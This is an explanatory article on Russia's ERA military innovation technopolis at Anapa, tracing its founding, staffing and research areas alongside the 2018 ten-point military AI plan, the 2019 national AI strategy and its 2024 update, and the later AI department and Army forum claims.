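# The ERA Military Innovation Technopolis in Russian Military AI Policy

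## What the ERA technopolis is and how it was set up

The Military Innovation Technopolis "ERA" is a research, training and prototyping campus that the Russian Ministry of Defence runs at Anapa, a resort town on Russia's Black Sea coast. President Vladimir Putin created it by decree in June 2018. Its research covers artificial intelligence, lasers, small satellites and biotechnology, among other subjects. Its planners wanted a staff of civilian scientists, officers, and conscripts who do research as their military service. "Technopolis" here means a small science town, with laboratories and workshops next to flats, a swimming pool and an ice rink.

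Most of what outsiders know about ERA comes from the ministry's speeches, interviews in the military press, and recruitment leaflets. The more detailed independent accounts date mainly from 2018, when much of the campus was still a plan. The staff and laboratory numbers below are therefore mostly targets, and those for 2020 don't show who actually worked there that year.

### Founding

Putin told the ministry in September 2017 to "study the issue" of a military innovation centre, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Scientists in Military Uniforms* (2018). Nikolsky's *With Era Technolopolis, Russia puts the focus on futuristic research* (2018) reports that Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu approved the concept on 18 December 2017, a draft decree went out for public comment in January, and Putin signed the final version, Decree 364, on 25 June 2018. The site was a former ministry resort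 of 17 hectares.

UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported when the decree appeared that its stated purposes were to build an infrastructure for innovation and to form an effective model for organising research that strengthens the country's defence. ERA was therefore an experiment in how to run military science as well as a place to do it, and officials often repeated the second purpose. In an interview translated by the US Army journal OE Watch, Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov described the future campus as a base for testing a new way for scientific, educational and industrial organisations to work together.

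The ministry had planned an official opening for 1 September 2018. It had promised only a first stage for that month, consisting of an assembly hall, housing for the conscripts, a sports complex and some technical facilities. The builders had until 2020 to finish the whole site. On 18 September Shoigu told the ministry's collegium, its senior board, that the research complex at Anapa was "already operational", according to Interfax's *Era technopolis to boost development of military systems*. He said that the laboratories already had state-of-the-art equipment, but did not say how many were working.

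### Who runs it

ERA belongs to the ministry. Its first chief, Colonel Fyodor Dedus, had been deputy head of the federal defence procurement service, which the government abolished in 2014, and deputy chairman of the armed forces' research and development committee. Mikhail Kovalchuk, a civilian, took charge of scientific direction. He is president of the Kurchatov Institute, the Moscow research centre that grew out of the Soviet atomic bomb project, and Nikolsky describes him as close to Putin since the 1990s. Kovalchuk still had a leading role at ERA in 2021, when he signed an editorial in its journal as chief editor and head of the technopolis's research projects.

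Three other state bodies appear repeatedly in accounts of ERA and of Russian military AI. The first is the ministry's innovation directorate, formally called the Main Department of Research and Technological Support of Advanced Technologies. In July 2018 its acting chief, Major General Roman Kordyukov, explained to the military press what ERA would work on.

The Advanced Research Foundation is a separate state fund for high-risk defence research. Russia set it up in 2012, and it is usually compared to the US agency DARPA. Nikolsky put its budget at 3 to 4 billion roubles a year, about $70 million, most of it for university projects with both military and civilian uses. The foundation was a partner in ERA from the start and planned to carry out some of its projects there.

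The Russian Academy of Sciences, which dates from the 1720s, is the national academy and is not under military command. Kremlin remarks, reprinted in 2024 by the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, describe it as the country's main scientific and expert centre. The academy co-hosted the March 2018 conference that led to the ten-point plan for AI.

It is normal in Russia for the state to be involved in every part of an arrangement like this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a 2021 survey for the Pentagon's AI centre, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues found that state-owned companies and federal money led the whole Russian AI sector, civilian as well as military. They also reported concern among Russians that this dependence discourages initiative and risk-taking. Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers the Russian model traditional and top-down,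 with one idea borrowed from the United States, that of shared platforms on which military and civilian organisations cooperate. ERA fits that description closely.

### From idea to prototype

The campus has three parts, which the ministry calls clusters. The research cluster is for laboratory work and simulation. The education cluster teaches serving personnel, cadets and students who take military specialities at civilian universities. The production cluster builds prototypes. Ministry officials spoke in 2018 of 18 laboratories with 800 pieces of advanced equipment, about 1,400 flats and some 2,000 people working on site.

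Suppose, as an invented example of the process the ministry intends, that the navy wants software to pick out a submarine from background noise. ERA first selects the project based on whether it meets a present or future need of the armed forces. Kordyukov said that each project has its customer, so the navy would be involved from the beginning. Researchers then develop the software and try it in simulation, with conscripts helping. The production cluster puts it into a working device. Experienced military specialists and defence companies test the device together, and several test ranges are within easy reach of Anapa. If the device works, a manufacturer takes it over.

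Dedus promised that the whole process would take no more than three years. According to Nikolsky, it usually takes five to ten in Russia, long enough for advances in computing to make a system obsolete before it is finished. The steps are ordinary, so any time saved would have to come from putting the customer, the laboratory and the workshop in one place.

It is less clear whether ERA would commercialise inventions that could sell outside the army. Kordyukov said in July 2018 that this was not part of its task. Eight days after his remarks appeared, the ministry advertised research posts there with bonuses that could come out of revenue from commercialised projects. Nikolsky reconciles the two by treating commercialisation as a later goal. Eurasia Daily Monitor was more doubtful, pointing out that the ministry had already claimed ownership of everything invented at its research facilities.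 The question would matter to small and medium-sized firms considering a move to Anapa, and Popov had named such firms among those the project should help.

Outside organisations work with ERA under formal agreements. On 24 August 2018, at the ministry's Army-2018 exhibition, ERA signed an agreement with Innopolis University, an IT university in Tatarstan. The agreement created a legal and organisational basis for joint research projects, experimental work and the exchange of scientific information, according to the Government of Tatarstan's *The University of Innopolis signs an agreement with Military innovative Technopolis ERA* (2018). The announcement named no project, budget or deadline, which is usual for a framework agreement, since it allows two institutions to cooperate without committing them to it.

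### Staff and science companies

The ministry's July 2018 advertisement promised about 2,000 skilled jobs at ERA, half of them for researchers. Basic pay was a modest 21,000 to 37,000 roubles a month ($350 to $600). Bonuses could raise this to between $1,150 and $1,400, but the largest bonus was a share of the wages for unfilled posts, so it would shrink as those posts were filled. The offer also included free housing by the sea.

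The conscripts belong to science companies, units in which young people with scientific training do research as their military service. The ministry formed the first ones in 2013 and attached them to its own institutes and to defence firms. By 2018 there were twelve, not counting those for ERA, and about 2,000 conscripts had passed through them. The ministry credited these soldiers with more than 127 patents, over 700 models, programs and algorithms, and close to 2,000 papers. The companies are also meant for recruitment, and the ministry said that 17 per cent of the soldiers had taken jobs with defence contractors.

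However, Nikolsky found social media posts in which some former members complained about hours lost to commuting, routine updates to obsolete software, and days spent helping at the ministry's exhibitions in volunteers' uniforms. ERA would solve some of these problems, since its conscripts live beside laboratories meant for them.

The number of conscripts at ERA is uncertain even for the first year. Nikolsky reports four companies of 198 conscripts each, or 792 in total, while Eurasia Daily Monitor gives about 200 for all four together. The smaller figure is much more likely, because conscripts serve for one year and twelve companies of 198 would have taken in nearly 2,400 people every year, more than the ministry counted over the whole period since 2013. The number of companies later grew. A March 2023 recruitment leaflet, Era Technopolis' *8 научная рота ВИТ «ЭРА»* ("8th Science Company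 of ERA"), invited students to join that company and work in a laboratory that develops Russian hardware and software and models the actions of forces and future weapons.

### Where AI stands among the research areas

Officials have described ERA's subjects differently on different occasions. The table below gives lists from three officials, Kovalchuk's 2021 editorial, and a short, undated article on the French defence website Meta-Defense. The Meta-Defense article is the weakest of the five sources.

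| Date | Who gave the list | Fields | AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for 2018 | Popov, in OE Watch | Nanotechnology and biotechnology; information and telecommunications; data protection | No |
| March 2018 | Dedus, in Bendett | Information and telecommunication systems; AI; robotics; supercomputers; machine vision and pattern recognition; information security; nanotechnology; energy and life support; bioengineering and biosensors | Yes |
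| July 2018 | Kordyukov, in Eurasia Daily Monitor | IT and automated control systems; information security; robotics; energy, technology and life support | No |
| 2021 | Kovalchuk | Technologies modelled on nature; medicine; photonics; AI | Yes |
| Undated | Meta-Defense | Small spacecraft; weapons on new physical principles; geo-information; underwater acoustics; AI | Yes |

The gaps matter less than they seem to because Kordyukov's four headings are broad, and AI would fit under automated control or robotics. But no list puts AI first, and even Dedus, who named it explicitly, listed it with at least eight other fields. ERA is a general campus for military science, and AI is one of its subjects.

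Its journal gives the same impression. Kovalchuk's editorial introduces work on automatically summarising large bodies of text, machine learning for radar, controlling groups of vessels and diagnosing faults in satellites. It also introduces work on biofuel from microorganisms for Arctic settlements and future lunar bases, slow-release medicines, and a lie detector that works inside an MRI scanner. The editor's column for the first issue of 2022, *Колонка главного редактора* (2022), is about biological threats and genetic technology. A second Era Technopolis leaflet for the eighth science company recruits for a laser research laboratory.

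### A new closed city?

Western writers who noticed ERA in 2018 looked for a Soviet precedent. *Russia Wants to Build a Whole City for Developing Weapons* (Bendett, 2018) compares it to the secret science cities of the Cold War, where the state gathered specialists around one laboratory or institute to work on nuclear weapons, rockets or biological research. Some of these cities had tens of thousands of inhabitants, and many did not appear on public maps.

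ERA resembles a closed city in its method. In both cases the state picks a site, builds laboratories and flats together, adds schools and shops, and expects that concentrating people and facilities there will produce weapons. But ERA is much less secretive. Guards controlled who entered and left a closed city, whereas ERA prints its street address on leaflets and publishes a journal. With two thousand people, it is also closer in size to a large institute than to a city, and it has a dozen main tasks where a closed city usually had one. Bendett thought Skolkovo, a newer precedent, was just as informative. The government launched this technology centre outside Moscow with great publicity in 2010, and in his judgement it fizzled out.

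Nikolsky and Eurasia Daily Monitor both preferred to compare ERA to a *sharashka*, a Stalin-era design bureau whose engineers were prisoners. They used the comparison to contrast people's motives for staying, not to suggest that ERA holds anyone captive. A *sharashka* could keep its best people because the alternative was a labour camp, while ERA's civilians can leave for better pay at a private company. ERA's conscripts cannot leave until their year of service ends. ERA's location in Anapa makes it harder to keep civilians because the city is far from Russia's established research centres. Nikolsky noted that China tends to place comparable military research inside large universities, where the scientists already work.

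The defence ministry's case for ERA is that Russia can make up for having fewer resources if the state organises research itself, with scientists, soldiers and manufacturers working to meet a single customer's needs. Sceptics say that organisations like ERA produce mostly announcements and that the useful systems come from elsewhere.

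## The ministry's case: the 2018 conference plan and the 2019 national strategy

The ministry set out its case for state-organised AI research at a conference in March 2018, three months before Putin signed the decree that created ERA. The conference, "Artificial Intelligence: Problems and Solutions – 2018", took place on 14 and 15 March at Patriot Park, a military exhibition site near Moscow. The ministry hosted it with the Ministry of Education and Science and the Russian Academy of Sciences. AI developers and users attended from Russia and abroad. Afterwards, ministry officials released ten recommendations, the fourth of which was to build an AI laboratory at ERA.

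Shoigu called on civilian and military designers to work together on AI to "counter possible threats in the field of technological and economic security of Russia", as Bendett reported in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up* (2018). Technological and economic security is a broad enough category to include most civilian AI research.

Deputy Defence Minister Yury Borisov told the conference that AI would help Russia prevail in cyberspace and win information wars, according to *Russia*, a January 2019 Defense One article. Some scholars think that Russian strategists expect AI to bring a revolution in military affairs, but Chatham House (2021) considers Borisov's view less radical than that. He presented AI as a way for Russia to get better at something it already did.

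### Why organisation might make up for money

In April 2018 Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military technology, estimated that Russia's annual domestic investment in AI was around 700 million roubles, or $12.5 million, while American and Chinese companies were spending billions. One forecast for 2020 was 28 billion roubles, but it is unclear whether this was private investment, as Bendett described it, or planned government spending, as Defense One did. Chatham House reports that American researchers published 58 times as many papers on machine learning as Russian researchers between 2010 and 2018.

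The ministry's leaders concluded that if they couldn't outspend their competitors, perhaps they could "out-organize" them, as Bendett (2018) puts it in *Here is How the Russian Military Is Organizing to Develop AI*. Some Russian writers have argued along similar lines. According to Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, they reason that Russia spends much less on defence than the United States, so it needs cheaper ways to counter threats and should concentrate on a few important technologies instead of trying to catch up in everything.

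There was already a lot of work to organise. Deputy Defence Minister Nikolai Pankov said in March 2018 that hundreds of departments in Russia's military universities were working on AI, robotics and similar subjects. The United Instrument-Making Corporation, a defence manufacturer, had been leading an AI project for three years with the academy, several universities and more than 30 private companies. The ministry was also running a competition for robotics designers. A central body could in principle stop two institutes from working separately on the same problem and tell both what the armed forces needed.

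The military and private companies could help each other in electronic warfare. Russian units in Syria, eastern Ukraine and Crimea were recording the signals of American and other Western aircraft, ships and missiles, which no private company could have done. Bendett expected the military to use these recordings to train machine-learning software that would improve its electronic warfare. Private companies had already done well in image and speech recognition, as Bendett noted in *Putin Orders Up a National AI Strategy* (2019), and the military could use their skills. The state controlled the data, so it was in a good position to bring the two sides together.

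Edmonds and colleagues thought Russia might not need to make the basic AI discoveries itself, because it could follow closely behind global advances and benefit from them. They compared AI to the internet, where Russia contributed little to the original research but became a leader in using the result as a weapon. They also thought the Russian state can force results when its leaders care enough about a priority, and that this sometimes makes up for poor planning.

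This argument is reasonable for a country that wants a few specific military uses of AI, but weaker for one that wants to lead the field, because better organisation can't supply the researchers or computer chips it lacks.

### The ten recommendations

The table follows Bendett's summary of the plan. The Federal Agency for Scientific Organisations, which appears twice, managed the academy's institutes at the time.

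| Point | Proposal | Bodies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consider a proposal by Moscow State University and the academy's Informatics and Development research centre for a consortium on big data and AI | Academy of Sciences; the ministry; Ministry of Education and Science; Ministry of Industry and Trade |
| 2 | Step up efforts to establish a Fund for Analytical Algorithms and Programs, as a source of expertise on automated systems | Academy of Sciences; the ministry; Ministry of Education and Science; Ministry of Industry and Trade |
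| 3 | Prepare proposals for a state system to train and retrain AI specialists | Ministry of Education and Science; Academy of Sciences; the ministry |
| 4 | Create a laboratory at ERA for advanced AI software and technical solutions | The ministry; Federal Agency for Scientific Organisations; Moscow State University; Informatics and Development research centre |
| 5 | Prepare proposals for a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence | Academy of Sciences; Advanced Research Foundation |
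| 6 | Organise research on AI trends in Russia and abroad, including the social impact of AI | The ministry; Ministry of Education and Science; Academy of Sciences |
| 7 | Hold war games on how AI changes military operations at the tactical, operational and strategic levels | The ministry |
| 8 | Prepare proposals for a system to check whether "intellectual technologies" meet given requirements | Advanced Research Foundation; Academy of Sciences; Ministry of Education and Science; Federal Agency for Scientific Organisations |
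| 9 | Discuss all these proposals at the Army-2018 and National Security Week forums in August 2018 | All interested federal executive bodies |
| 10 | Hold an AI conference every year | The ministry; Ministry of Education and Science; Academy of Sciences |

The ministry and the academy each appear in seven of the ten points. The ministry was to act alone only on the war games. Much of the plan is preparation. Three points call for proposals, under point 1 four bodies were to consider an existing proposal, and under point 9 officials were to discuss the rest. Bendett's summary includes no budgets, and only the last two points have a timetable.

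A plan based on coordination also needs a coordinating body, and the National Centre in point 5 came closest to being one. Bendett compared it to the Joint AI Center, which the US military was setting up to bring its AI projects together. But the plan only called for the academy and the Advanced Research Foundation to draft proposals for the centre, with no role for the ministry in drafting them.

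Edmonds and colleagues found that the recommendations centred on government action and did not mention private entities, even though Shoigu had called for public-private cooperation at the same conference. Bendett thought that the proposals on training and on ERA might implicitly leave some room for private firms.

### The AI laboratory at ERA

Under point 4 of the plan, the ministry was to create a laboratory at ERA with the Federal Agency for Scientific Organisations, Moscow State University, and the Informatics and Development research centre. The laboratory was to produce advanced AI software and technical solutions. Bendett described the campus around it as a place where the military and the private sector could work together on AI, robotics and automation.

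Moscow State University and the Informatics and Development centre, the proposed partners for the laboratory, had also proposed the consortium in point 1. If both points had gone ahead, the same scientists could have coordinated civilian research through the consortium and adapted the results for the armed forces at ERA. This is an inference from the list of partners, since the recommendations don't explain how the consortium and the laboratory would relate to each other. Point 4 doesn't mention the Advanced Research Foundation, although the foundation was a partner in ERA as a whole.

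ERA did not legally exist when the conference met, so the ministry was assigning a laboratory to a campus it still had to build. In July 2018 Bendett wrote that the ministry was already carrying out this point, because construction was under way at Anapa and the first soldiers from the science companies were on their way there. Those were signs of progress on the campus, but they did not show that the AI laboratory had staff, equipment or a project.

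### Why "roadmap" is a loose name

Writers in 2018 and 2019 often called the ten points a roadmap. Bendett did too, but he wrote in July 2018 that the plan was not yet an official one. In January 2019 he described it as a set of guiding principles for the conference's participants, not an official document. Putin had not approved it, and Russia still had no presidential document on where AI research should go or what resources it should get.

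The name is also confusing because civilian organisations announced another Russian AI roadmap in October 2018, as part of a national programme on digital technologies. According to Defense One, the programme's contributors included an academy institute for system programming, two technical universities, the nuclear corporation Rosatom and Russia's largest mobile phone operator. The ministry was not publicly among them.

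Sber, a state-owned bank that was turning itself into a technology company, wrote the final version, published in October 2019. It divided AI into fields such as computer vision and speech recognition and estimated the cost of each. The total was 392 billion roubles up to 2024, including 57 billion from the state budget, according to Edmonds and colleagues. The ten points from the 2018 conference included no comparable breakdown or cost estimates.

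### The national strategy of 2019

In January 2019 Putin told the government to work with Sber, then called Sberbank, and submit proposals for a national strategy by 25 February. On 27 February he ordered that the strategy be finished by 15 June, as Bendett reported in *Russia Racing to Complete National AI Strategy by June 15* (2019). Bendett thought that the strategy might build on the ten points, and that the order reflected concern about competitors outspending Russia. Sber drafted the strategy, and Putin approved it on 10 October 2019 by Decree 490. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the decree into English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019).

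The strategy contains the first definition of AI in Russian law. It defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm, and can achieve results on specific tasks at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity. The set includes software, data-handling procedures and communications infrastructure. The strategy treats robotics and the control of unmanned vehicles as related areas in which AI is an essential component. The definition does not distinguish civilian from military uses, so it would cover the software in both delivery drones and attack drones.

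The strategy aims to improve quality of life, ensure national security and the rule of law, and build a competitive economy with a leading position in AI. The government was to support research, software development, access to data, computer hardware, training and new regulation. One of the strategy's principles is technological sovereignty, meaning that Russia should rely mainly on Russian AI. According to Nadibaidze, Putin has also argued that Russia must ensure its technological sovereignty in AI.

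Apart from the reference to national security, the strategy says almost nothing about defence. It does not mention ERA, the ministry or the March 2018 conference. Its examples come from healthcare, schools, factories, finance and public services. One of its obligatory principles forbids using AI to intentionally harm people or organisations. Read literally, this would rule out AI in many weapons, and CSET's translation contains no exception for the armed forces. The most likely explanation is that Sber was writing about the civilian economy and left weapons to others.

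The strategy applies to the defence ministry in a general way. Like other federal executive bodies, such as the agriculture ministry, it must take the strategy into account in its own projects. State-owned corporations, some of which make weapons, must base their planning on the strategy. These provisions give neither ministry a particular task in AI.

Civilians were also in charge of carrying out the strategy. A government commission on digital development coordinates the work, and the strategy provides for an association to represent businesses and research organisations. CSET's *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of a notice from the Ministry of Economic Development, describes an AI subcommittee co-chaired by the minister, Maxim Reshetnikov, and Sber's chairman, Herman Gref.

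The strategy did not include a budget. The government added one in August 2020 through a federal AI project, again drafted by Sber. Edmonds and colleagues report that the project's funding came to about 36 billion roubles, down from a proposed 128.4 billion. In December 2020 a deputy prime minister told Putin the total was higher, at 86.5 billion, including 24.6 billion from the federal budget and 55 billion that was due to come from Sber, a state-owned bank. The government was using its control over the bank to make up for some of the money it was not spending itself, which is close to what the argument for coordination would recommend.

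### The 2024 update

Most of the strategy's targets had no figures in 2019. For example, the number of AI specialists was to be "significantly increased" by 2024. Russia updated the strategy in February 2024 and added figures for many of its aims. The table gives the main figures, as reported in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

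| Measure | Starting level | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.073 exaflop | 1 exaflop |
| AI specialists graduating each year | 3,048 in 2022 | 15,500 |
| Annual market for AI services | 12 billion roubles in 2022 | 60 billion roubles |
| Annual corporate investment in AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, so computing capacity would have to grow nearly fourteenfold to meet the first target. The number of graduates would have to grow fivefold.

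The update was more modest about Russia's place in the world. Under the 2019 text, Russia was to join the world leaders in AI and, by 2024, produce microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as any foreign ones. By 2024, CSIS found, the strategy acknowledged that Russia had limited access to advanced computing and to international scientific cooperation. It concentrated on applying AI, often by adapting models developed abroad. This fits the ministry's original argument better than the 2019 ambitions did, because adapting existing technology takes less money than trying to invent it.

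CSIS describes the strategy as dual-use and considers it highly likely that civilian investment in AI will strengthen the armed forces. It bases this judgement mainly on Russia's wartime economy and acknowledges that outsiders can see little of the classified military programmes.

### How the two plans were meant to fit together

In practice, the armed forces would draw on the specialists, data, computing power and chips that the civilian strategy supplied. This was plausible because the two sides' technical priorities overlapped. In March 2018 the Advanced Research Foundation proposed that the ministry standardise its AI work under four headings: image recognition, speech recognition, control of autonomous military systems, and information support for weapons over their service life. The national strategy's list of AI technologies includes computer vision and speech recognition. A civilian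 laboratory that improved image recognition would therefore help with one of the ministry's likely priorities, even without a request from the ministry.

Several of the ten points also have close counterparts in the strategy. Both documents provide for training specialists, studying where AI is heading and how it will affect society, and checking whether systems meet set requirements. The consortium in point 1 resembles the strategy's association of businesses and research organisations. These similarities do not show that Sber borrowed from the ministry's plan, since, as Bendett pointed out, the White House's AI strategy of February 2019 covered many of the same subjects, including research, standards and the workforce. The ERA laboratory and the war games, the most clearly military of the ten points, have no counterpart in the strategy.

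According to Defense One, the academy and the Advanced Research Foundation took part in both the March 2018 plan and the later civilian roadmap, so people there could carry ideas from one to the other. But the 2019 strategy created no joint committee with the ministry, no shared budget and no procedure for passing civilian results to ERA. The foundation worked under the Military-Industrial Commission, which reports directly to the president, while the strategy came under the government's digital commission.

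Putin had authority over both sides and addressed them separately. In April 2025 he told the Military-Industrial Commission that AI would be decisive for the future of Russian weapons, and that integrating protected, Russian-made AI into automated command systems was a priority. CSIS reported four years into the full-scale war in Ukraine that Moscow was creating a National AI Headquarters above the ministries to coordinate the use of AI across regions and sectors. The ten-point plan had proposed a National Centre about eight years earlier.

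## What was carried out: ERA's output, the AI department and the exhibitions

The AI laboratory at ERA is the clearest case of the ministry carrying out one of the ten points. According to Edmonds and colleagues, the ministry made ERA its main centre for developing and testing military AI in 2019 and opened the laboratory in 2020. Both dates come from ERA's own website, which is reasonable evidence that the laboratory opened, but not that it has produced anything the armed forces use.

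Most of the other nine points either went to civilian bodies or left no public trace.

### What became of the ten points

The plan's most ambitious proposal was a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence. At the Army-2022 forum, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said a centre of that name would open in September 2022, as Buchaniec (2022) reported for the American defence website C4ISRNET. It was to study AI in business, science and government, and to help research institutes and technology companies expand their AI programmes. Another national AI centre already existed at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which also helps other universities with AI research. Russia therefore had two national centres, but neither had a publicly known role in coordinating military projects.

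The government also funded civilian AI research directly. In July 2021 it opened a competition for 5.4 billion roubles in grants to AI research centres, according to Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021). The competition covered 14 areas, from tools for analysing and verifying AI systems to uses in medicine and agriculture. The verification tools are the closest match to point 8 of the ministry's plan.

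| Point | Subject | What is publicly known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consortium on big data and AI | Nothing after 2018 | No public trace |
| 2 | Fund for algorithms and programs | Nothing after 2018 | No public trace |
| 3 | Training AI specialists | The national strategy took up training, with numerical targets from 2024 | Taken up by civilian bodies |
| 4 | AI laboratory at ERA | Opened in 2020, according to Edmonds and colleagues | Done |
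| 5 | National Centre for AI | A civilian centre was due in September 2022, according to Buchaniec | Taken up by civilian bodies |
| 6 | Research on AI trends | The ministry's innovation directorate collected and analysed information on scientific advances in general | Done in part |
| 7 | War games on AI | Nothing after 2018 | No public trace |
| 8 | Checking AI against requirements | Civilian grants for verification tools from 2021, according to Skoltech | Taken up in part by civilian bodies |
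| 9 | Discussion at forums in August 2018 | Army-2018 took place, but no account of the discussion is known | No public trace |
| 10 | Yearly AI conference | Edmonds and colleagues list only the 2018 meeting, but the Army forum held its own AI conference | Replaced by other events |

The ministry had good reason to keep war games secret, so they may well have taken place. A consortium or a fund is harder to hide because it needs members and money from several organisations, so it is more likely that nobody set those two up.

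Some civilian institutions were unstable too. In May 2022 the government abolished the AI subcommittee that Reshetnikov and Gref had co-chaired, according to a 30 May 2022 newsletter from CNA, the American research organisation that published the survey by Edmonds and colleagues. The civilian strategy lost a coordinating body three months before the defence ministry announced its own AI department.

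### ERA's laboratories and staff

Builders finished much of the campus. The March 2023 leaflet from Era Technopolis labels a laboratory building, an administrative centre, a telecommunications centre and two residential blocks. The eighth science company worked in a computing laboratory called "testing laboratory 7". If ERA numbers its laboratories in order, it had at least seven by then, compared with the 18 officials had mentioned in 2018. The companion leaflet from ВИТ «ЭРА», the Russian abbreviation for the technopolis, describes a laboratory that studies adaptive optics and how laser beams pass through materials.

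ERA also gained conscripts, some of them from other parts of the ministry. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *Three scientific companies arrive in Era technopolis in Anapa* (2021) that the ministry had moved three existing science companies to Anapa in January 2021. The move enlarged ERA without giving the ministry any more researchers. Two of the companies had been working for the Aerospace Forces, and the third for the directorate responsible for nuclear safety.

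That same month, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) reported, 150 university graduates from more than 30 regions took the military oath at ERA. They were to work on AI and supercomputers, among other subjects. GUAP, an aerospace university in St Petersburg, reported another intake of 176 on 3 August but did not give the year. Conscripts serve for twelve months, so two intakes of this size each year would mean a little over 300 conscripts at a time. This is a rough estimate, since the two ceremonies may have been years apart.

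There is no similar figure for civilians to compare with the 2018 plan for about 2,000 skilled jobs. Since then, the ministry has publicised oath ceremonies and published recruitment leaflets, but no known count of the scientists who came. Without one, it is hard to tell whether ERA became a research centre with conscript assistants or mainly a place where conscripts do research for a year and leave.

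### Partners and products

The survey by Edmonds and colleagues names the Advanced Research Foundation and Rostec as ERA's partners in AI research. Rostec is a state-owned defence conglomerate of about 800 organisations, so it could manufacture what ERA designed. The survey does not describe a specific AI product from either partnership.

ERA's role as a meeting place is easier to document. On 29 and 30 July 2020 it hosted the fifth conference on "The Robotization of the Russian Armed Forces". Speakers from the ministry's 46th Central Research Institute discussed machine vision for robots and how the armed forces were already using them. The institute helps draft the ministry's proposals for buying weapons, so ERA's researchers could hear from people with influence over procurement. The ministry and the Kurchatov Institute also founded ERA's peer-reviewed journal to publicise ERA's results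 and bring civilian and military scientists together.

CNA (2020) reported that AI research at ERA was continuing. The most specific product in the 2021 survey is the Nanorazvedchik ("nano-scout"), a small reconnaissance quadcopter that ERA developed with a company called Detsima. Edmonds and colleagues classed it as a prototype in field tests, the second of four stages that run from basic research to production systems accepted by the military. The quadcopter may not use AI, since they included any system that a report had linked to AI or autonomy, and their entry for it mentions only reconnaissance.

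A system in use usually leaves more evidence. For example, Rostec's Bylina, which is meant to identify and jam enemy transmitters without an operator, passed formal tests in 2017 and took part in a large exercise that year. Units began receiving it in 2018, and the ministry aimed to equip all its electronic warfare brigades by 2025. Although outsiders still can't check how well its software works, they can trace it from testing to named units.

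No known public report traces an AI system from ERA in the same way. ERA has announced a laboratory and research subjects and shown prototypes and joint projects, but adoption by the armed forces remains undocumented. The armed forces may still have adopted some of ERA's work. The ministry may have classified the most useful work, and another manufacturer's product could contain ERA software without public credit.

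### The AI department

On 31 May 2021 Mikhail Osyko, a member of the government's Military-Industrial Commission, announced at an AI conference in Sevastopol that the ministry would set up an AI department with its own budget. He said that the work should be complete by 1 December and that the ministry would have a "customer for artificial intelligence" from the following year, TASS reported. In defence procurement the customer is the body that orders and pays for a system. Osyko said the department's tasks would resemble those of an existing department for advanced interdisciplinary research.

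ERA already had customers for individual projects, if Kordyukov's description in 2018 was accurate, but a department with its own money could decide what the armed forces as a whole needed from AI, then order it from ERA, Rostec or a private company. Osyko expected the department to help most with practical application, "something that is missing today". He made this admission more than three years after the March 2018 conference and a year after the AI laboratory at ERA had opened.

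On 17 August 2022, more than eight months after the deadline, the ministry confirmed that the department existed. Alexander Osadchuk, head of the ministry's Main Directorate for Innovative Development, told the Army-2022 forum that the department was meant to speed up the use of AI in weapons and military equipment. His published statement gives no starting date, so the department may have opened on time without an announcement.

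Buchaniec suggested the AI department could be a counterpart to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had become fully operational two months earlier. But the American office was responsible for expanding the use of AI throughout the US military, while Osadchuk spoke only of weapons and equipment.

Five days later the department's chief, Vasily Yelistratov, said that it was using experience from the war in Ukraine, according to TASS's *Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems* (2022). He said troops were sending back "all the necessary information" for making weapons "more efficient and smarter". A war could plausibly supply such information, since recordings from combat can be used to train and test software. However, Yelistratov did not name a weapon that the department had improved or explain how the information reached its developers.

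The department's relationship with ERA is unclear. None of these announcements mentions the technopolis, even though the ministry had made it the main centre for military AI in 2019. The simplest arrangement would be for the department to order research and ERA to do some of it, but no published agreement or contract shows this. Osadchuk's directorate also had a different name from the one that oversaw ERA in 2021, and it is unclear whether one replaced the other.

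Little has become public about the department since 2022. Its budget, staff and contracts are unknown, so it is unclear whether it became the powerful customer that Osyko had promised or a small office inside a larger directorate.

### AI at the Army forums

Much of the public evidence for Russian military AI comes from the Army forum. Edmonds and colleagues report that the forum gave AI more attention each year up to 2020 and included a multi-day AI conference. The innovation directorate chose which AI projects to show there. It also oversaw ERA, so it had a stake in how its own AI work was judged.

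At Army-2021 ERA had its own exhibition of joint projects. Aviation & Defence Universe (2021) reported that First Deputy Defence Minister Ruslan Tsalikov presented awards there to companies and organisations that worked with the technopolis. The article describes AI, information processing and biotechnical systems as long-standing subjects at ERA. It doesn't identify any exhibit or explain what the winners had done, so the ceremony is evidence that ERA had working partners by 2021 but not of what they had achieved.

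Army-2022 ran from 15 to 21 August, six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Bendett and Edmonds (2022) report in *ARMY-2022 Recap* that over 1,500 exhibitors displayed more than 20,000 weapons and systems. They treat the official attendance figure of nearly 1.9 million with caution.

Yelistratov made the boldest claim about AI at the forum. TASS's *Russian defense ministry introducing AI technologies in army* (2022) quotes him as saying that it was "present in all weapons", especially high-precision ones. He also predicted that future wars would be wars of machines, though the ministry was still paying close attention to training its soldiers.

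Yelistratov's claim of AI in all weapons is hard to reconcile with Osyko's complaint, fifteen months earlier, that practical application was missing. The two men probably meant different things by AI. Edmonds and colleagues found that Russian reports often credit a weapon with "AI components" but give few or no details. If Yelistratov was counting any missile that corrects its own course, his claim would be easier to believe, but we would learn little from it about newer methods such as neural networks.

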